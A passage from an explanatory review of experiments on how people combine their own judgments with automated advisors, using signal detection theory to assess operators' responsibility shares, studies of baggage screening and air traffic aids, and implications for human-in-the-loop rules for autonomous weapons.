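| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 15% | 15% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 1.7 | 1.1 | 36% | 23% |

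The pivotal shares in the last column come from putting Douer and Meyer's measured cutoff differences into the standard model, assuming symmetrical cutoffs. Douer and Meyer did not calculate these shares themselves.

As predicted, the operator's responsibility share was lower with the more sensitive advisor and higher for the more sensitive operators. The strong operators used the weak advisor almost exactly as they should have. The largest error occurred when weak operators had the strong advisor. Their responsibility share should have been 12%, but it was 46%.

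The cutoffs account for this gap. After a light from the strong advisor, a weak operator should move the cutoff 1.95 from the midpoint, but these operators moved it only about 1.0. In the standard model, cutoffs of −1 and +1 give a responsibility share of 47%, almost exactly what Douer and Meyer measured. The same calculation comes within about four points of the measured share in the other three pairings. The operators acted as if a red light multiplied the odds of a defect by 2.7, when it multiplied them by 7. A factor of 2.7 would be correct for an advisor that was right on about 73% of items, but this one was right on about 87%.

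With the strong advisor, the weak operators reached a joint sensitivity of 2.0, below the advisor's own 2.3. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the lights, but they had little financial incentive to score well. Each participant received a fixed payment, and one person in each group won another 100 shekels in a lottery weighted by score. With 15 people in a group, scoring 10% higher raised a participant's expected winnings by less than one shekel.

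The operators' d′ values in the table measure how distinguishable the rectangles were, and people who judge length by eye may do worse. The strong operators with the weak advisor had the right cutoff difference, but their joint sensitivity was 2.1, below the 2.3 that their rectangles allowed.

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) supports this suspicion. It repeated the two weak-operator pairings with 30 new operators, each watched by an observer. The responsibility shares were similar to before, at 81% with the weak advisor and 49% with the strong one. With the strong advisor, operators rejected 85% of defective items and 62% of intact ones after a red light, and 30% and 10% after a green light. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.75 for the operators' own judgments, though the true figure was probably somewhat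 higher because averaging people with different cutoffs lowers such estimates. If their d′ was 0.75, the best responsibility share with the strong advisor would have been about 3%, so the comparison with 12% may understate how far these operators were from ideal.

### An advisor that flags most items

The second experiment tested the prediction that weak operators have a much larger share of responsibility with the lenient advisor than with the strong advisor whose criterion matched theirs. All 30 students judged the harder rectangles and worked with both advisors.

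| | Matched advisor, predicted | Matched advisor, measured | Lenient advisor, predicted | Lenient advisor, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's responsibility share | 12% | 43% | 73% | 85% |
| Cutoff after red | −1.95 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Cutoff after green | +1.95 | +1.0 | +4.6 | +0.6 |
| Advisor's pivotal share (calculated) | 92% | 62% | 61% | 23% |

The responsibility share rose with the lenient advisor, as Douer and Meyer had predicted, even though this advisor was much more sensitive than the operators. The result in the matched condition was 43%, close to the 46% in the first experiment.

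Douer and Meyer argue that the operators used the lenient advisor nearly correctly. Most of its lights were red, and the operators' cutoff after a red light was only 0.3 from the best value. Their cutoff after a green light was far too low, but green lights were rare. The argument is partly right because very high cutoffs all lead to nearly the same decisions.

But the operators still did not trust the green lights enough. With a cutoff of 0.6, they would have rejected about one in seven of the items with green lights, although 99% of those items were intact. When calculated from the measured cutoffs, the lenient advisor's pivotal share falls from 61% to 23%, a larger drop than for the matched advisor.

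The participants also rated the lenient advisor's ability to tell intact items from faulty ones at 3.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.9 for the matched advisor, although the two were equally sensitive. They seem to have mistaken a lenient criterion for poor sensitivity, which may explain why they discounted the lenient advisor's green lights, even though these were more reliable than the matched advisor's.

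### What a correlation of 0.98 leaves out

Across the six conditions of the two experiments, the correlation between the predicted and measured responsibility shares was 0.98. Douer and Meyer conclude that the model generally predicts behaviour quite accurately, except when weak operators have a much better advisor.

A correlation shows how closely the points follow a straight line, but the line need not be the one on which predictions and measurements are equal. Here, the line of best fit starts at a measured share of 37% for a prediction of zero and rises by 0.58 points for each predicted point. The predictions range from 12% to 87%, but the measurements only from 43% to 85%. The average difference between them is 17 points. Someone who had guessed 66% for every condition, which is the average of the measured shares, would have been off by 16 points on average. (Nobody could have known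 to guess 66% beforehand.)

The correlation also rests on only six averages, two of which come from the same pairing, and it doesn't show how well the model predicts an individual's behaviour. The theory is very good at ranking the conditions by the operator's contribution, but much worse at predicting its size.

In these experiments, every group of operators had an average responsibility share of at least 43%, though much of their contribution consisted of overruling the advisor's correct verdicts. The paper's main conclusion is that a person who works with a far better system will almost inevitably contribute little. This describes what a rational operator would do with such a system, and perhaps what people would do if the difference in sensitivity were larger than Douer and Meyer tested.

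The error may also grow as advisors improve. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment with 127 participants that varied task difficulty and aid reliability. It concludes that operators use aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful.

### Overestimating oneself or underestimating the advisor

Douer and Meyer attribute the error to overconfidence, since people often overestimate their own ability, especially when they perform poorly. But the cutoffs alone can't distinguish overconfidence from underestimating the advisor. In the inspection task, the best cutoff is ln(H_adv/F_adv) divided by the operator's d′, so underestimating the numerator produces the same error as overestimating the denominator. If an operator's d′ is 1 and the advisor's is 2.3, the operator will choose cutoffs of about ±1 either by judging the advisor correctly but believing their own d′ is 2,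 or by judging themselves correctly but believing the advisor's d′ is 1.2.

The participants' ratings offer some independent evidence. In the first experiment, weak operators rated their own ability at 4.5 out of 7 on average, not far below the strong operators' 5.3. Participants rated the strong advisor at 5.4. In the second experiment, weak operators rated the matched advisor at 5.9 and themselves at 4.1. They evidently knew the advisor was better, but a seven-point scale cannot show whether they knew how much better.

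The experiment with observers gives the clearest sign of overestimation. The operators rated themselves at 4.3 and the weak advisor at about 3.7, although their rectangles gave them no advantage over it. Douer and Meyer suggest that people see an advisor's mistakes as evidence of what it is like, but don't see their own mistakes that way.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested whether people's use of an advisor depends on whether they trust it more than themselves. Their 80 students first did a similar inspection task alone, with an average d′ of 1.8. Half then worked with an advisor whose d′ was 2.6 and half with one whose d′ was 1.05. On a five-point scale, the students' confidence in their own decisions averaged 3.5. Those who trained with the better advisor then rated their trust in it at 3.4 on average,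 about the same as their confidence in themselves, although the advisor was clearly better at the task.

However, confident students used the advisor no less than others, so Wiczorek and Meyer no longer think that overconfidence is the main cause. Trust did predict the advisor's use, but only modestly. Students who trusted the advisor more after training moved their cutoffs further after green lights (r = 0.31) and reached a higher joint sensitivity (r = 0.32).

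Wiczorek and Meyer suggest instead that people treat the task as teamwork. A person working with an assistant may feel that both should contribute, whichever is better at the task. This would explain why operators follow good advice too little and still take some notice of poor advice. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it. Their evidence against overconfidence is also limited, because they measured each student's confidence with a single question, and an unreliable measure can hide a real correlation.

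### Learning how good the advisor is

The ideal operator knows the advisor's hit and false-alarm rates, but the participants in the inspection experiments had to learn them. A cautious person might reasonably give less weight to an advisor whose accuracy is uncertain.

But uncertainty about the advisor's accuracy explains little of the error by itself. In 50 practice items, an advisor that is right 87% of the time gives about 44 correct verdicts, while one that is right 73% of the time gives about 37. Someone who started with no idea of the advisor's accuracy and counted exactly would estimate it at about 86% after practice. With a d′ of 1, they should then use cutoffs of about ±1.8, which is much closer to the best value of ±1.95 than to the measured ±1.0. The participants probably did not keep count, because they were judging rectangles at the same time and the feedback concerned their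 own answers.

Wiczorek and Meyer tested the effect of feedback directly. All their students received feedback during training, but only half continued to receive it in the main part of the experiment. The table shows how far the students moved their cutoffs after each light from where they set them when working alone. The best shift is calculated from the advisor's accuracy and the students' average unaided d′.

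| Advisor's d′ | Feedback | Shift after red | Shift after green | Best shift | Joint d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | Yes | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 2.6 | No | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 1.05 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1.05 | No | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

With feedback, students gave the better advisor almost exactly the influence the theory predicts. Without feedback, they moved their cutoffs only about half to two-thirds as far as they should have. Feedback did not raise their trust ratings, so they may have learned to use the lights without changing their opinion of the advisor.

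If the weaker advisor's errors were independent of the students' errors, an ideal operator would have moved the cutoff by about 0.5 and raised the joint sensitivity from 1.8 to about 2.0. Wiczorek and Meyer nevertheless describe any use of this advisor as misuse, because it was less sensitive than the students. The students shifted their cutoffs by close to the ideal amount, yet the joint sensitivity fell to 1.6, so giving the advisor too much weight cannot explain the loss. The students may have examined the items less carefully once they had help, or lost concentration during the 200 items of the main block.

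Douer and Meyer's participants also received feedback after every item, but the weak ones still moved their cutoffs only half as far as they should have with the strong advisor. One possible reason is that they never worked without the lights. Wiczorek and Meyer's students judged 120 items alone before they saw any advice, so they could learn how accurate they were. They then practised with the advisor on 80 items, compared with 50 in Douer and Meyer's study. They also needed to move their cutoffs less, because they were more sensitive. Neither study varied the amount of unaided practice, so the results can't separate these explanations.

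### Knowing the advisor's bias

An operator may also respond better if someone explains how lenient the advisor is. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 participants searched sonar images for underwater mines. In some blocks, an automated system drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. The system had two settings, both with a d′ of 2.0. The stricter one gave false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines. The more lenient one gave false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. Only half the participants learned the false-alarm rate before each block.

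The change of setting should alter how an operator interprets the rectangle. With the stricter setting, a rectangle multiplies the odds of a mine by 6.5, and its absence divides them by 4. With the lenient setting, a rectangle multiplies the odds by only 3.75, but its absence divides them by 7.6. An operator who adjusts for both differences should be about equally ready to report a mine overall under either setting.

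The informed participants behaved this way, with average cutoffs of 1.12 for the stricter setting and 1.09 for the lenient one. The uninformed participants reported mines more readily with the lenient setting, lowering their average cutoff from 1.12 to 1.01. A designer could therefore make uninformed operators more lenient just by making the advisor more lenient.

The informed participants trusted the system more at either setting, but they were no better at telling mines from other objects. The researchers had told them the system's false-alarm rate, but had said only that it might find more or fewer mines, so they knew less about how much to trust the system when an image had no rectangle. They also received no feedback on their decisions during these blocks.

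### Advisor or decision-maker

An ideal operator with full power to overrule the advisor makes the same decisions whether the advisor recommends an action or provisionally decides on it. In Saad and Meyer's experiment, however, people contributed less when they supervised the automation than when it advised them.

The result fits the teamwork explanation, since people may feel less need to contribute when the machine already seems to be making the decision. Wiczorek and Meyer had suggested that assigning responsibility more clearly might change how much people rely on an advisor. A supervisory role might help weak operators who overruled the strong advisor too often, by bringing their influence closer to the ideal. But it could make strong operators, who already used the weak advisor correctly, follow it too much.

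The description can also affect how people see their own performance. Guillory, Nastasi and colleagues (2026) found that people had a higher opinion of their own accuracy when the technology they worked with was described as a "tool" rather than a "teammate".

### How people judge the operator's contribution

After working with each advisor, participants in the inspection experiments rated statements about their contribution, such as whether they could have done as well without the system. Weak operators gave themselves an average of 4.3 out of 7 with the weak advisor and 2.5 with the strong one. Strong operators gave themselves 4.9 with the weak advisor and 3.9 with the strong one. In the second experiment, the ratings were 4.2 with the lenient advisor and 2.3 with the matched one.

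Across the six conditions, these ratings correlated at 0.94 with the measured responsibility shares, and Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contribution quite accurately. Participants recognised when they were contributing more or less. But a rating of 2.5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to an exact percentage, so it cannot show whether the weak operators realised that their share with the strong advisor was almost four times what it should have been.

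Participants' sense of how much they contributed also seems to come mainly from their impression of the advisor. Douer and Meyer used a statistical model to trace how the experimental conditions affected the ratings. In both experiments, participants' opinion of the advisor's ability explained more of the effect than their measured contribution did. Someone who thinks highly of an advisor may therefore report relying on it heavily while still overruling it far too often.

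Participants also rated whether a person aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Weak operators gave this statement 5.9 for the weak advisor and 4.3 for the strong one, well above the ratings of their own contribution. Douer and Meyer standardised both sets of ratings and concluded that people judge others much as they judge themselves. Standardising removes any difference in overall level, so the comparison shows only that both ratings fell when the advisor improved. The statement is also more about duty than contribution, and participants may have thought that someone could contribute little and still be responsible.

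The experiment with observers allowed a more direct comparison, because the operator and observer in each of the 30 pairs answered the same questions separately afterward. The observer sat behind the operator and could see the rectangles, the lights, the operator's decisions and the results. Operators rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the weak advisor and 2.5 with the strong one, while observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1. Both groups thought the operators contributed less with the strong advisor, but observers saw a much smaller drop. When asked at the end to compare the two advisors, operators reported relying much more on the strong one, whereas observers thought the operators had relied on it only slightly more.

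Douer and Meyer relate this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character or ability and overlook their circumstances. An observer who watches a person press the buttons may not fully consider how much the light influenced the choice. The observers in this experiment could clearly see the light and had no stake in who was blamed. In a study of a factory control room, Douer and colleagues found that managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the operators' causal contribution justified.

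## How much of the advisor's sensitivity reaches the final decision?

An operator can give the advisor as much influence as an ideal operator would and still gain nothing from it. Suppose the inspector and the advisor both have a d′ of 1, and the inspector follows the light on a random 52% of items and ignores it on the rest. The advisor's pivotal share is then 52%, the same as for an ideal operator. But each would be right on about 69% of items alone, so the inspector is still right about 69% of the time and the joint sensitivity stays at 1. The ideal operator is right 74% of the time, with a joint sensitivity of 1.30, because they follow the light only when their own evidence is too weak to overrule it.

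Researchers measure how much people benefit from advice by comparing the sensitivity they achieve to the best that they and the advisor could achieve together. Douer and Meyer's weak operators fell far short of this, doing worse than their strong advisor would have done alone.

### Seven rules for combining two judgments

In three experiments, Bartlett and McCarley showed people images of randomly mixed blue and orange pixels and asked which colour was dominant. Each pixel had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. According to the cover story, the images were mineral samples that an automated advisor had tested chemically. The advisor had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time, which the participants knew.

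In the first and third experiments, the advisor gave its verdict and a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second, it gave only the verdict. Participants in the third experiment also earned points for correct answers. The final analysis of each experiment included 36 participants. They practised on 50 images alone and 50 with the advisor, then judged 100 alone and 100 with the advisor. After every image, the screen showed whether they had been right.

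Bartlett and McCarley used each participant's unaided sensitivity to calculate how well the participant and advisor would perform together under seven rules for combining their judgments. Two of these rules need the advisor's full evidence: optimal weighting, which adds the operator's and advisor's evidence in proportion to their sensitivities, and uniform weighting, which counts them equally. The contingent criterion rule uses only the advisor's verdict and moves the operator's cutoff by the ideal amount after each verdict.

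The other four rules combine two yes-or-no answers:

- Under the no/no rule, the pair reports noise only if both members do, so either can trigger a "signal" response.
- Under "best decides", the more sensitive member makes every decision.
- Under probability matching, the operator gives way in 93% of disagreements, because the advisor is right 93% of the time.
- Under the coin-flip rule, the operator gives way in half of them.

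The next table gives the joint sensitivity under each rule for an operator with a d′ of 2.2, roughly the participants' unaided average. The last column is Bartlett and McCarley's comparison, pooled over the three experiments.

| Rule | Joint d′, calculated | Prediction minus participants' actual d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 3.72 | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | 3.68 | +0.92 |
| Contingent criterion, ideal cutoffs | 3.37 | +0.69 |
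| No/no | 3.23 | +0.46 |
| Best decides | 3.00 | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | 2.93 | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | 2.55 | −0.27 |

The no/no rule looks better in this table than it would in practice. It catches 99% of signals but gives false alarms on 19% of noise cases. If signals and noise are equally common, it gets 90% of cases right, the same as the coin-flip rule. Its higher d′ would help only someone who wanted such a lenient criterion.

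### What the participants gained

The advisor raised the participants' d′ by 0.54 on average. Ideal use of the verdict alone would have raised it by 1.23, so they obtained about 44% of the available benefit. In the first experiment, their accuracy rose from about 84% to 90%, but they could have reached 93% by copying the advisor every time.

The strength ratings made no detectable difference to the gain, which was 0.48 with ratings in the first experiment, 0.55 without them in the second, and 0.58 with ratings and points in the third. Bartlett and McCarley doubt that participants failed because they could not work out the correct weights. Uniform weighting requires no knowledge of anyone's sensitivity, and in this task it would have done almost as well as optimal weighting.

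Probability matching came closest to the participants' sensitivity, but the participants do not seem to have used it. Someone using it would give way in 93% of disagreements and so hardly ever contradict the advisor, whereas the participants contradicted it much more often. Bartlett and McCarley estimated that the participants' cutoffs after the two verdicts averaged −0.54 and +0.60, about half the ideal ±1.19. With a d′ of 2.2, these cutoffs would be ideal if a verdict multiplied the odds by about 3.5, but it actually multiplied them by 14.

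Douer and Meyer found the same error, but some of the possible explanations don't apply here, because these participants knew how accurate the advisor was, had practised without it and received feedback throughout. The students in Wiczorek and Meyer's study also received feedback, but they largely avoided the error with the better advisor, perhaps because they had more practice.

The average cutoffs also don't explain the whole loss. If every participant had used cutoffs of about ±0.57, the joint sensitivity would have been roughly 3.0, but it was about 2.7. Differences between participants could explain the gap. If half of a group ignored the advisor and half used it perfectly, the group would have the same average shift but an average d′ of about 2.8.

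### Small adjustments or outright deference

To find out which strategy the participants had used, Bartlett and McCarley fitted several models to their responses. They scored each model on how closely it fit, with a penalty for complexity, so that lower scores were better. The no/no rule scored 4,120 and "best decides" scored 2,652. Two models that were more flexible did better, with almost equal scores. One assumed that people shifted their cutoffs by an amount estimated from the data, and scored 2,375. The other assumed that each person gave way in a fixed proportion of disagreements, and scored 2,374.

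If operators move their cutoffs, they should overrule the advisor mainly when their own evidence is strong, whereas if they give way at random, the strength of their evidence should not matter. The model in which people give way at random fitted well only if their rates of giving way were spread evenly from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley thought such an even spread implausible and tentatively preferred the cutoff model.

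They also related it to "sluggish beta", people's tendency in detection tasks to adjust their criterion too little when prevalence or payoffs change. If this tendency also limits how people respond to advice, the error may have little to do with their opinion of the advisor. However, McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that pairs of people combined their judgments much more efficiently than people did with an automated aid. A general tendency to adjust the criterion too little would not by itself explain that difference.

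*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested the cutoff model further, using a task in which people classified cases from numerical readings. One group had readings with a larger spread, which made its task harder. A mixture of the cutoff and deference models, in which people choose one strategy or the other at random on each trial, fitted better than either model alone.

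An operator who behaves this way gives the verdict too little weight on some trials, and on others follows it even though their own evidence may be strong enough to overrule it. Moving the cutoffs further would correct only the first kind of mistake. Because the two kinds have opposite effects on the advisor's influence, its pivotal share could be close to ideal while the pair's accuracy was not.

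### Why neglecting a weak advisor costs little

Bartlett's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), describes a further experiment with the same task and advisors that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the two better advisors improved people's sensitivity, yet people fell further below the ideal with them than with the weakest advisor.

This is because weak advice deserves little weight, so an operator who neglects it is nearly right to do so. The table shows how many decisions in 1,000 would be correct for an operator with a d′ of 2.2, assuming signals and noise are equally common and each advisor is equally accurate on both. These are theoretical values, not Bartlett's results.

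| Advisor correct | Advisor's d′ | Ideal cutoffs | Cutoffs moved half as far | Advisor ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 868 | 867 | 864 |
| 85% | 2.1 | 918 | 907 | 864 |
| 96% | 3.5 | 969 | 953 | 864 |

An operator who moves the cutoffs only half as far makes one fewer correct decision per 1,000 with the weakest advisor, 11 fewer with the middle one and 16 fewer with the best. With the best advisor, the operator also makes fewer than the 960 correct decisions that the advisor would make alone. An operator could therefore look well adjusted to a poor advisor and badly adjusted to a good one while making the same proportional error with both.

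*Leaving money on the table* found that performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was most difficult. A harder task lowers the operator's own sensitivity, so the cutoffs should ideally move further, as they should with a better advisor. In both situations, people did not increase their dependence on the aid enough.

Operators can also give a poor advisor too much weight. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, people may keep relying on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75% (a d′ of 1.35), even when they would do better to ignore it. An ideal operator would never be worse off with such an aid, since even a weak independent verdict contains some information. The 75% threshold therefore reflects how people use advice, and it should vary with their own ability.

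### Advice that drives the decision directly

The models described so far treat the operator's evidence as a single value compared with a cutoff. Evidence-accumulation models also explain how long a decision takes. In these models, evidence for each possible response builds up over time, and the operator gives the response whose evidence reaches its threshold first. *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues) applied such a model to simulated air traffic control, in which people judged whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other.

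Advice can excite the response it recommends, so that evidence for that response builds up faster, or inhibit the opposite response, so that evidence for the opposite response builds up more slowly. Suppose a response needs 100 units of evidence, and the radar display adds 20 units a second to "conflict" and 16 to "no conflict". Without advice, the operator reports a conflict after 5 seconds.

If advice of "no conflict" inhibits the "conflict" response by 8 units a second, the operator reports no conflict after about 6 seconds. If it instead excites the "no conflict" response by 8 units a second, the operator gives the same answer after about 4 seconds. The difference is greatest when the display provides no evidence. Excitation could then determine the decision by itself, because it would eventually bring a response to the threshold, while inhibition could not, because it only holds a response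 back.

Strickland and colleagues had 24 people make 2,400 decisions each, half with an aid that was right 90% of the time. When the aid was right, people were correct on 94% of trials, compared with 89% on matching trials without it. When it was wrong, they were correct on only 73%. In the model, these effects came from inhibition, so the participants still needed evidence from the display before they could respond.

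Together, these figures give an overall accuracy of about 92%, slightly higher than the aid or the person achieved alone. In the standard model, an ideal operator who cared only about accuracy would have reached about 95%. But the participants had reason to be cautious, because following wrong advice reduced their bonus nine times as much as rejecting correct advice. An operator who knew those penalties should have followed the aid only when the probability that its advice was correct was at least 83%.

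Under that scheme, the ideal operator would treat a verdict from the aid as multiplying the odds by only 1.8, instead of the 9 that the aid's accuracy justified. The participants' accuracies correspond to a factor of about 2 to 5. By this rough calculation, they gave the aid more influence than would have maximized their expected bonus, but less than its accuracy alone justified. Strickland and colleagues had told participants which mistake was worse, but not the exact penalties.

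*Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time in the same kind of task. People treated the less reliable aid mainly as an advisor. With the more reliable one, they accumulated evidence directly from its advice, which gave it a more autonomous influence on their decisions. People who trusted the aid more also accumulated more evidence this way. The 95% aid affected choices and response times more than the 75% aid did. When people decided correctly despite incorrect advice, they took longer to respond than they did without an aid.

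The signal detection formulas assume that advice leaves the operator's own sensitivity unchanged, which may not hold under direct accumulation. If the advice helps to reach the threshold, the operator may respond after taking in less of the display than they would alone. A d′ measured without the aid would then overstate the operator's contribution when using it. Accuracy need not fall if the advice is very good, but the operator is less able to catch mistakes in the advice.

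Response times also show whether advice makes processing more efficient. In the first experiment of *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), students classified shapes with an aid that was right 82% or 50% of the time. Even when the aid was right, they generally processed the shapes no more efficiently than without it. They responded more slowly with the 50% aid than with no aid, even though its advice was no better than chance for choosing between two categories.

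Zhang and colleagues excluded four of their 36 participants because they were right less than half the time on difficult shapes when the better aid was wrong. The team took this as a sign that the four were not engaging with the task. But these four probably also deferred most to the aid, so excluding them may make the aid's influence look smaller than it was.

### Novices and certified baggage screeners

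The operator's own sensitivity limits how much an advisor can add. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* with 30 certified airport screeners and 30 novices, who searched X-ray images for guns and knives. Half of each group had an automated aid available. Those with the aid could choose whether it gave a general warning, framed the suspected weapon or stayed off.

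| | d′ without the aid | d′ with the aid | Weapons located without the aid | Weapons located with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1.15 | 1.49 | 42% | 57% |
| Certified screeners | 2.29 | 2.33 | 74% | 78% |

The aid clearly helped the novices and had almost no effect on the screeners' d′. The evidence that the two groups benefited differently is weaker, because that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The difference in locating weapons was clearer (p = 0.009). Each group had only 15 people, and three of the screeners with access to the aid never switched it on.

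The screeners' criterion also became more lenient with the aid, which d′ does not show. Estimated from their average d′ and cutoff, their hit rate rose from about 76% of the bags containing a weapon to 84%, and their false-alarm rate rose from about 6% to 9%. (Chavaillaz and colleagues describe this shift as reducing hits and false alarms, but their figures indicate that both rose.) An airport might well accept the extra false alarms to find more weapons, even though the screeners became no better at telling the bags apart.

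The screeners' own high sensitivity doesn't explain why they gained so little from the aid. The aid was right 75% of the time and never missed a weapon, although it sometimes framed the wrong item or flagged a harmless bag. If these two errors were equally common, it flagged about a quarter of the harmless bags. An ideal screener with a d′ of 2.3 could then have reached about 3.2 by accepting every bag the aid cleared and judging the flagged ones with a lenient cutoff. An ideal novice could have reached about 2.7. Neither group could have known this at the start, since both had been told only that the aid might sometimes fail.

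Chavaillaz and colleagues found that screeners agreed with 76% of the aid's warnings and novices with 58%. They suggest that the screeners judged the aid's reliability better, since 76% is close to its actual reliability. But screeners recognise more weapons, so they would agree with more warnings even if they ignored the aid. The unaided groups' results, with the same assumption about the aid's errors, imply that screeners would then have agreed with about 62% of warnings and novices with about 41%. The aid therefore raised agreement by a similar amount in both groups.

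Untrained people may use advice less efficiently when screening baggage than when judging coloured pixels. *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance* describes three experiments in simulated baggage screening with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Performance came closest to that predicted by the coin-flip rule, the least efficient rule tested. Finding a weapon requires a search as well as a judgment, so operators may not know how much of the relevant evidence they have seen.

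### The wider pattern in studies of AI advice

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two, by a standardised difference of 0.23. Tasks that required a decision tended to show losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination usually did better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

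An ideal operator with independent evidence would gain whether the advisor was weaker or stronger. People moving their cutoffs too little would explain the difference. When the advisor is weaker, they lose only part of a small benefit. When the advisor is stronger, they overrule too many of its correct verdicts, and the loss can exceed what their own evidence adds. The average loss therefore depends on which experiments the analysis includes, and is not a fixed effect of pairing a person with a machine.

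More recent experiments have looked at what might persuade people to use good advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), participants steered a simulated ship to avoid another vessel. An aid recommended which way to turn and was right about 87% of the time. In an earlier study with a similar task, people had followed its advice only 71% of the time. They accepted 89% of recommendations to turn right, which agreed with the navigation rules they had learned, but only 63% of recommendations to turn left.

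Pharmer and colleagues then included the navigation rules in the aid's calculations and told participants about this beforehand. People followed the advice more often and avoided collisions by a safer margin. Because both the aid's method and the instructions changed, the explanation alone may not account for the improvement. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence in each recommendation did not help. People also followed the advice less on difficult problems, where they might be expected to need it more, apparently because the aid made more mistakes on those problems and people lost trust in it.

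People can follow an aid as often as it is right and still use it poorly. In the inspection task, the ideal weak operator agrees with 98% of the strong advisor's verdicts, although only 87% of them are right. To agree with only 87%, the operator would have to reject some verdicts that their own evidence gave them no good reason to doubt.

### Changing how and when the advice appears

Ratings had not helped in Bartlett and McCarley's first study, so in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* they tried other ways of presenting the advisor's evidence. According to Bartlett's thesis, the formats included confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, verbal descriptions and descriptions arranged along a scale. Performance remained well below the ideal with every format, even likelihood ratios, which give the operator the exact number by which to multiply the odds.

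Timing may matter more when the advice directs people's eyes to part of an image. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) had untrained people search mammograms in which a computer marked suspicious areas with red boxes. One image in ten contained a cancer. The computer marked the cancer in 60% of those images, marked the wrong place in 20% and marked nothing in the other 20%. It also put a box on a quarter of the healthy images.

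In earlier experiments of this kind, correct marks helped people find cancers, but people missed many more cancers when a mark was in the wrong place or absent. Kunar therefore compared showing the marks immediately with showing them after people had searched the image themselves. With delayed marks, people missed fewer cancers overall and gave no more false alarms. When Kunar let people choose whether to see the marks, they chose to see them on only 34% of trials.

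One possible reason for the benefit is that the first search lets people gather their own evidence before a box attracts their attention. However, expecting marks later may make that search less thorough. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people examined less of an image on the first search if they expected computer marks afterwards than if they expected none.

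The simulated baggage-screening experiments with the 93% aid also varied when its diagnosis appeared, but performance stayed similar. That aid gave its diagnosis as text, without marking a place in the image. A delay may therefore help mainly by keeping marks from steering the search, and may have little effect on how much weight people give the diagnosis.

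## What follows for rules that a human must make the final decision?

An ideal inspector with a d′ of 1 makes every final decision in the inspection task, yet agrees with 98% of the verdicts of an advisor with a d′ of 2.3. Douer and Meyer conclude from cases like this that simply requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

Role responsibility means the duties for which others hold a person accountable, while causal responsibility means how much the person's actions influence the outcome. A rule can assign role responsibility to anyone, but causal responsibility depends on how well the person and the machine detect signals, and on the decision criteria they use. If the machine is far better, an operator who wants the best result will mostly follow its advice, and one who insists on contributing more will do so mainly by overruling correct advice. No rule about who makes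 the final decision can therefore produce both a large human contribution and the best decisions from such a pair.

Douer and Meyer worry that the operator may then take the blame for outcomes they hardly influenced. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who bears the moral and legal responsibility when a system fails.

Their argument rests on the premise that meaningful human control requires some causal responsibility, which they measure with the responsibility share. A low responsibility share is not sufficient evidence by itself, but the pivotal share of 92% in this pairing supports their argument.

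### Approving an attack and stopping one

Douer and Meyer chose an autonomous weapon as their main example because governments had answered public concern about such weapons by promising human control. American policy at the time required designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. British policy ruled out offensive systems that attacked without human involvement.

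A hypothetical weapon detects every object in an area and classifies each as a target or as noise, which here includes civilians and friendly forces. As in the earlier calculations, targets make up 20% of the objects, and the operator and the machine both use a criterion of 2.7.

Suppose the operator has a d′ of 1 and the machine has a d′ of 2.3. In the standard model, the machine classifies 199 of every 1,000 objects as targets, and 46 of these are harmless. An ideal operator rejects nine of the 199 recommended attacks, six of them on harmless objects, and orders three attacks that the machine did not recommend. Together they attack 41 harmless objects per 1,000, compared with 46 for the machine alone. The operator's responsibility share is 11%, even though the operator makes the final decision on every attack.

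The result is the same whether an attack needs the operator's approval or goes ahead unless the operator stops it, provided the operator has enough time and can also order an attack. This is because the calculation uses only how often each verdict occurs with each final action, not whether the operator has to press a button to bring that action about.

The two arrangements are no longer equivalent under time pressure. If the operator fails to respond in time to a random tenth of the objects, about 174 attacks occur per 1,000 objects when the operator must approve each attack, and about 194 when the operator can only stop attacks. No human has reviewed the extra 20. The responsibility share is a poor guide here, since it rises to 21% when approval is required and falls to 10% when it is not. The rise comes entirely from missed deadlines, which make the outcome harder to predict from the verdict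 even though they involve no human judgment.

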